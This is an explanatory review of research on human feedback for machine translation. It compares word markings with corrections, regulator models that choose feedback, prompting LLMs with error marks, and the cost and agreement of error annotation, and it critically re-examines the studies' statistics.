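Because automatic scores may treat corrections unfairly, Kreutzer and colleagues also asked three bilingual raters to compare the fine-tuned models with the baseline. The raters saw the English sentence and judged 120 translations from each model. According to the paper, 64 percent of the translations from the marking model were at least as good as the baseline's, and 65.2 percent of those from the correction model. These figures make the two models look equal, but they count ties as successes:

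| Fine-tuned on | Better than baseline | Equal | Worse than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markings | 43.0% | 21.0% | 36.4% |
| Corrections | 49.1% | 16.1% | 34.7% |

The first row adds up to 100.4 percent, so one of its figures must be slightly off. Without the ties, the correction model leads the baseline by 14.4 percentage points and the marking model leads it by 6.6. With each model, more than a third of the changed translations got worse.

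Kreutzer gives the number of comparisons as 300. If that means 300 for each model, the raters preferred the marking model about 129 times and the baseline about 109 times. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in five, so it isn't clear that people preferred the marking model. They preferred the correction model to the baseline by about 147 to 104, a gap that chance would produce less than one time in a hundred. Both calculations overstate the evidence for a preference, because three raters shared the same 120 translations and their judgments are not independent.

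This supports the argument that scoring against reference translations undervalues corrections, and it weakens the paper's conclusion that the two kinds of feedback brought "comparable gains". Comparing the two fine-tuned models directly would have been more sensitive than comparing each with the baseline. The raters also never saw translations from a self-trained model, so we can't tell from their preferences how much the human feedback contributed.

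### Training a second model on the feedback

In the dissertation, Kreutzer also used the feedback to train one program to correct translations and another to mark them, an idea similar to the 2018 reward estimator. Both programs built on multilingual BERT, a network already trained on large amounts of text in many languages.

The automatic corrector reads the English sentence and the machine's German translation, then writes a new German sentence. After training on the human corrections, it improved the baseline's output to a TER of 56.6, a BLEU of 26.4 and a METEOR of 45.1. The BLEU and METEOR scores were the best in the study, higher even than those from fine-tuning on references. The corrector raised BLEU by 2.5 points, more than the 2.1 points that the annotators' own corrections had achieved on other sentences from the same talks. It seems unlikely that it learned this from the annotators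 alone, and Kreutzer attributes much of the success to BERT's earlier training. Training the same corrector on references would have helped to separate the effect of the human corrections from that of BERT's earlier training. The translation model stays unchanged, so a user has to run both programs on every sentence.

The automatic marker labelled 99 percent of the words in its training data correctly, but only 87 percent in new sentences. Since annotators had left 87.5 percent of all words unmarked, a program that marked every word as correct would do about as well. Because wrong words were rare, Kreutzer had made each one count 20 times as much as a correct word in training, but many of the words the marker flagged were correct. Fine-tuning the translation model on its markings brought no improvement.

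The marker had only about 2,200 examples of wrong words to learn from, and the annotators often disagreed about how much of a sentence was wrong. More markings might solve the shortage of examples, and at ten seconds a sentence they would be fairly quick to collect. But with the data from 2020, only the corrections could train a useful second model. The comparison of fine-tuning results leaves out this advantage.

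## Later studies of marked errors, and Kreutzer's own qualifications

The 2020 study treated markings and corrections as alternatives, but a team could also pay for corrections of some sentences and markings of others, and use self-training for the rest. Kreutzer and Riezler had already simulated such a mixture in *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2019).

### A model that chooses its feedback

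Kreutzer and Riezler trained a second neural network, the regulator, to choose the feedback for each sentence. It read the German source sentence and the English hypothesis, then picked a correction, a marking or self-training. After each batch of 32 sentences, a program measured the change in the translation model's BLEU score on other sentences and computed a reward for the regulator:

reward = gain in BLEU / (cost + 1)

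Each character edited in a correction or word clicked in a marking counted as one unit of cost, and self-training had no cost. In the paper's examples, a correction cost 59 units and a marking cost 9. That correction would have to raise BLEU 60 times as much as self-training to get the same reward, so the formula strongly favours low-cost feedback.

No people took part. Reference translations served as the corrections, and the program made the markings with the longest-run rule of Petrushkov and colleagues. The regulator learned its policy on TED talks. The researchers then reset the translation model and let the regulator choose feedback for a collection of books, with these results on the test set:

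| Feedback | BLEU | TER | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 14.19 | 79.81 | 0 |
| Corrections | 14.87 | 79.12 | 1 billion |
| Markings | 14.74 | 78.14 | 93 million |
| Self-training | 14.73 | 78.86 | 0 |
| Corrections and markings | 15.00 | 78.21 | 142 million |
| All three | 14.80 | 78.70 | 41 million |

The mixture of corrections and markings got the best BLEU score, at a seventh of the cost of corrections alone. But each score comes from a single training run, and the scores for all five kinds of feedback are within 0.3 BLEU of each other. Markings cost 93 million units more than self-training and gained only 0.01 BLEU, although they improved TER by 0.7 points. On the TED talks, where the scores are averages of three runs, self-training scored better than markings on both measures (25.33 against 25.10 BLEU), and corrections did best, with 25.60 BLEU. Kreutzer and Riezler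 suggest that corrections did less well on the books because literary translations follow the original less closely, which makes them harder to learn from.

The absolute effort totals look wrong, since a billion units for 46,770 training sentences comes to about 21,000 edited characters per sentence. The ratio of about 11 to 1 between corrections and markings is more plausible, but it leaves out the time people spend reading. In the 2020 study, the gap in time was much narrower than the gap in actions, so the ratio in working hours is probably much lower than 11 to 1. Kreutzer concedes in the dissertation that the simulation may overestimate the effort of post-editing and underestimate that of self-training.

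The regulator also didn't learn which sentences needed which feedback. It performed much like a simple rule that uses the option with the best average reward three times out of four and otherwise picks another at random. So the simulation supports mixing kinds of feedback but doesn't show which sentences to mark, and the annotators in the 2020 study didn't agree on that.

### What Kreutzer concluded

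Kreutzer wrote in the dissertation's conclusion that marking "might constitute the sweet spot" between costly, over-edited corrections and unspecific ratings.

In the same chapter, Kreutzer lists the "superiority of supervised learning" as a limitation of the whole approach. She had repeatedly found, as with the eBay ratings, that methods that learn from rewards struggled to beat ordinary training on suitable examples. Self-training was another strong competitor, and when it was available, the regulator selected it most often.

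Kreutzer therefore considered it safer in practice to use feedback indirectly than to let it change the model directly. A company would collect feedback, use it to assess the system's quality, and then carefully select some of the rated data for ordinary retraining. Kreutzer thought companies might prefer this because it carries less risk and leaves their training procedure unchanged. With markings, for example, a team could retrain on the sentences that nobody marked and have translators rewrite the worst of the others.

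Developers can now also get corrections from machines. *North Small Translate* (2026), on a translation model from Cohere, describes how one system drafts a translation and a stronger language model corrects it. A program scores both versions and keeps the pair for training only if the correction scores better. One reason the paper gives for using synthetic post-edits is that human ones are scarce. Machine corrections weaken the economic case for markings, which depends on corrections being expensive. Human markings would then be worth paying for mainly where the stronger model overlooks errors or introduces new ones.

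### Marks as an addition to corrections

Markings can also help a model learn more from corrections that a company already has. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Supervised Learning with Contrastive Markings in Neural Machine Translation Training*, had a program compare the model's output with a correction or a reference and mark the words that differed. They then trained on both at once:

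L = α × L(corrections) + (1 − α) × L(markings)

The marking part is the weighted objective from 2020 with penalties, and α sets the balance. With 7,000 professionally corrected Wikipedia sentences, an α of 0.5 lowered TER to 30.7, compared with 31.3 for corrections alone. On TED talks with reference translations, the same setting lowered TER from 48.2 to 47.8. These gains are small but require no extra human work. They don't show that markings can replace corrections, because the program makes the markings from the corrections.

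The program translated the training sentences again after every pass through the data and marked the new output. When Berger and colleagues kept the first set of markings instead, the model improved at first and then got worse. They suspect that fixed markings work only for very small data sets, such as the one from 2020. Human markings are always fixed, because nobody is going to mark the same thousand sentences again after each pass.

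However, Petrushkov and colleagues successfully used fixed markings on 800,000 sentences, and Kreutzer and Riezler found that training on markings worked well only if they kept the machine translations fixed. Both teams ignored wrong words, whereas Berger and colleagues penalized them in their main experiments. The penalty, which has no natural stopping point, may have caused the trouble. If so, weights of 1 for correct words and 0 for wrong ones would suit a larger collection of human markings better. In 2020 these weights did almost as well as the penalty.

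### Marks in a prompt

With a large language model, a user can show the marks to the model without training it. In their 2024 study, Berger and colleagues had Llama 13B translate English software documentation into German, and three professional translators marked the wrong words. The researchers then gave the sentences back to the model with tags around the marked words and asked for a correction. The prompt also contained five similar sentences with their markings and reference translations. For comparison, they repeated this without the tags, and ran both versions with GPT-3.5 as well:

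| | Llama 13B, no marks | Llama 13B, marks | GPT-3.5, no marks | GPT-3.5, marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked words edited (%) | 7.30 | 14.76 | 76.70 | 78.36 |
| Unmarked words edited (%) | 1.76 | 3.60 | 15.85 | 13.90 |
| BLEU | 29.79 | 30.09 | 39.09 | 39.31 |
| TER | 54.56 | 54.70 | 48.37 | 48.32 |

The marks doubled the share of marked words that Llama edited, but it still left 85 percent of them unchanged. Its edits to unmarked words also doubled, so the marks made it edit more, but not more selectively. BLEU and TER barely changed.

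Three of the researchers also judged Llama's edits by hand and found them correct 67 percent of the time with marks and 32 percent without. They counted a sentence as a failure if the model had changed nothing, which partly explains the low figure without marks. They chose the 100 sentences with the most edits to marked words, so neither percentage applies to ordinary sentences.

GPT-3.5 found most of the errors by itself. The marks helped mainly by stopping it from changing some words that were already correct. Both models date from 2023, and current ones are far stronger, so marks in a prompt are probably useful now only for errors that a model can't find alone, such as failing to use a company's preferred term. Berger and colleagues don't report how long annotation took.

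Marks can also make people edit more. In the study by Sarti and colleagues, post-editors working into Italian changed more than twice as much text when the interface highlighted words, whichever method had selected the highlights.

Annotators agreed more closely in the 2024 study than in the 2020 one. On 43 sentences that all three translators had marked, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.306 for the share of words marked and 0.466 for the individual words. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) reports similar agreement, 0.456 and 0.501, for marked passages in two earlier sets of English–German translations. The low alpha from 2020 was based only on shares, so it may understate how well people agree on where the errors are. But the 2024 annotators were professionals with IT expertise rather than students, which could explain some of the difference.

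### Marks that guide a rewrite

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues had a language model write the right wording, since a marking doesn't supply it.

The researchers used 277 long answers from Llama 3.1 8B to questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, encyclopedia articles and research papers. Four annotators compared the answers in pairs, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons on a list, and chose the better answer. The same Llama model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from start to finish. Each new version was meant to be slightly better than the one before, and the researchers trained the model to prefer it. The marks showed the model where and why to revise, whereas in the 2020 study they served as weights on individual words. Their exact boundaries matter less here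 because the model could also change the text around a marked passage.

The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of answers, 9 percent longer than the 419 seconds for just choosing the better answer. Annotators had to read a difficult question and two long answers in either case, so the highlights and reasons added little time. The 9 percent is the extra time for adding marks to a comparison that someone is already making, not the time needed to mark a single answer.

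Human judges then compared answers from the trained models, and CH-Wang and colleagues converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The model trained on stepwise rewrites scored 1634, and the one trained on the annotators' rankings scored 1465. A lead of 169 points means judges should prefer the first model's answer about 73 percent of the time. The lead is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 247 points, because there were only 263 comparisons for seven models.

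The rewrites produced 1,303 training pairs and the rankings only 277, but this difference explains little of the lead. When the researchers cut the rewrites to the same number of pairs, the model trained on them still scored 1620.

A more serious gap is the lack of a control without human marks. CH-Wang and colleagues mention that Llama could have criticised and rewritten its own answers, but they did not test this. Without that comparison, the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the annotators' marks and how much from rewriting alone. The 2020 conference paper had left a similar question open. CH-Wang and colleagues also did not compare the marks with corrections written by people, or try the method on a larger model.

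Agreement between annotators on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this is not a concern, because nobody asked the annotators to mark everything and one annotator might well accept another's marks. Their argument is reasonable for matters of taste but less convincing for factual errors, where a mark is either right or wrong.

### Careless and careful marking

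Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, checked marks of that kind. They recruited 124 native English speakers through a crowdsourcing website to mark errors in one-line hotel descriptions that a language model had written from longer texts. Each worker saw two test items with obvious errors and could earn a bonus by passing both, but only 24 percent did. Experts at the travel company trivago examined 60 of the marks and found that 32 were on text without errors. The false marks were more common with long source texts, and Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked statements they couldn't quickly find in the source.

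The experts examined equal numbers of three error types, so the overall rate of false marks may differ from one half. But false marks on this scale would matter for training with penalties, because each one makes a good word less probable. The simulations by Petrushkov and colleagues don't show how much harm this does, since their method ignored rejected words instead of penalizing them.

Careful annotators have the opposite problem, which is that finding the errors takes time. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) now uses Error Span Annotation, the method of Kocmi and colleagues, in which people mark errors as minor or major and give each translation a score. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had two other groups annotate English–Russian translations from the 2024 conference. In-house annotators followed nearly the same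 procedure as the WMT annotators, while professional translators used a more detailed one:

| Annotators | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|
| WMT | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house | 2.46 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators | 6.31 minutes | 4.66 |

The in-house group took more than four times as long as the WMT annotators and marked five times as many errors. At least some of the extra marks were informative, since scores based on the WMT annotators' marks separated the eight translation systems (one of them human) into four distinguishable groups, and scores based on the in-house group's marks separated them into five. Scores based on the professionals' marks distinguished all eight.

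The times don't transfer to the single sentences of 2020, but the ratio suggests that careful marking might save much less time over correcting. If careful marking had taken four times as long in 2020, a sentence would have needed about 40 seconds, not far below the 50 or so for correcting it. Careful correcting would presumably take longer too, but probably by a smaller factor, because the correctors had already worked on nearly every sentence.

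Even trained annotators often mark different passages. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared several rounds of human annotation of the same translations. They used F1, a measure that is 1 if every error marked in one round overlaps an error marked in the other, and 0 if none does. F1 was only 0.51, even though a single shared character counted as an overlap. It was 0.43 when they counted the shared characters instead. The best of the four language models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.43 and 0.39 against the human annotators, so its marks matched a person's almost as well as another person's did.

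The instructions cause some of this disagreement. *Pearmut* (2026), which describes a tool for collecting such annotations, quotes instructions to mark the general area of an error, which "doesn't need to be exact". Approximate marks are good enough for scoring a translation or guiding a rewrite, but they are less suitable as word weights because every correct word inside the marked area gets a penalty.

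Starting from a machine's marks saves a modest amount of time. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports that revising automatic marks took 12 percent less time than marking from scratch for Chinese–English translations, and 2 percent less for English–German. Annotators still had to read everything. Skipping sentences saves more. Almaghout and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which filtering out apparently error-free segments cut the annotation budget by 24 percent.

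None of these evaluation studies compares marking with correcting. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) comes closer, because its professional translators first marked the errors in a translation and then corrected it with as few changes as possible. Because the same person did both, a researcher could check which edits repaired a marked error and which were a matter of taste, which the 2020 data hardly allow. But this design can't give a fair comparison of the time each task takes, since the translators had already read the sentence and found its errors before they started correcting it.
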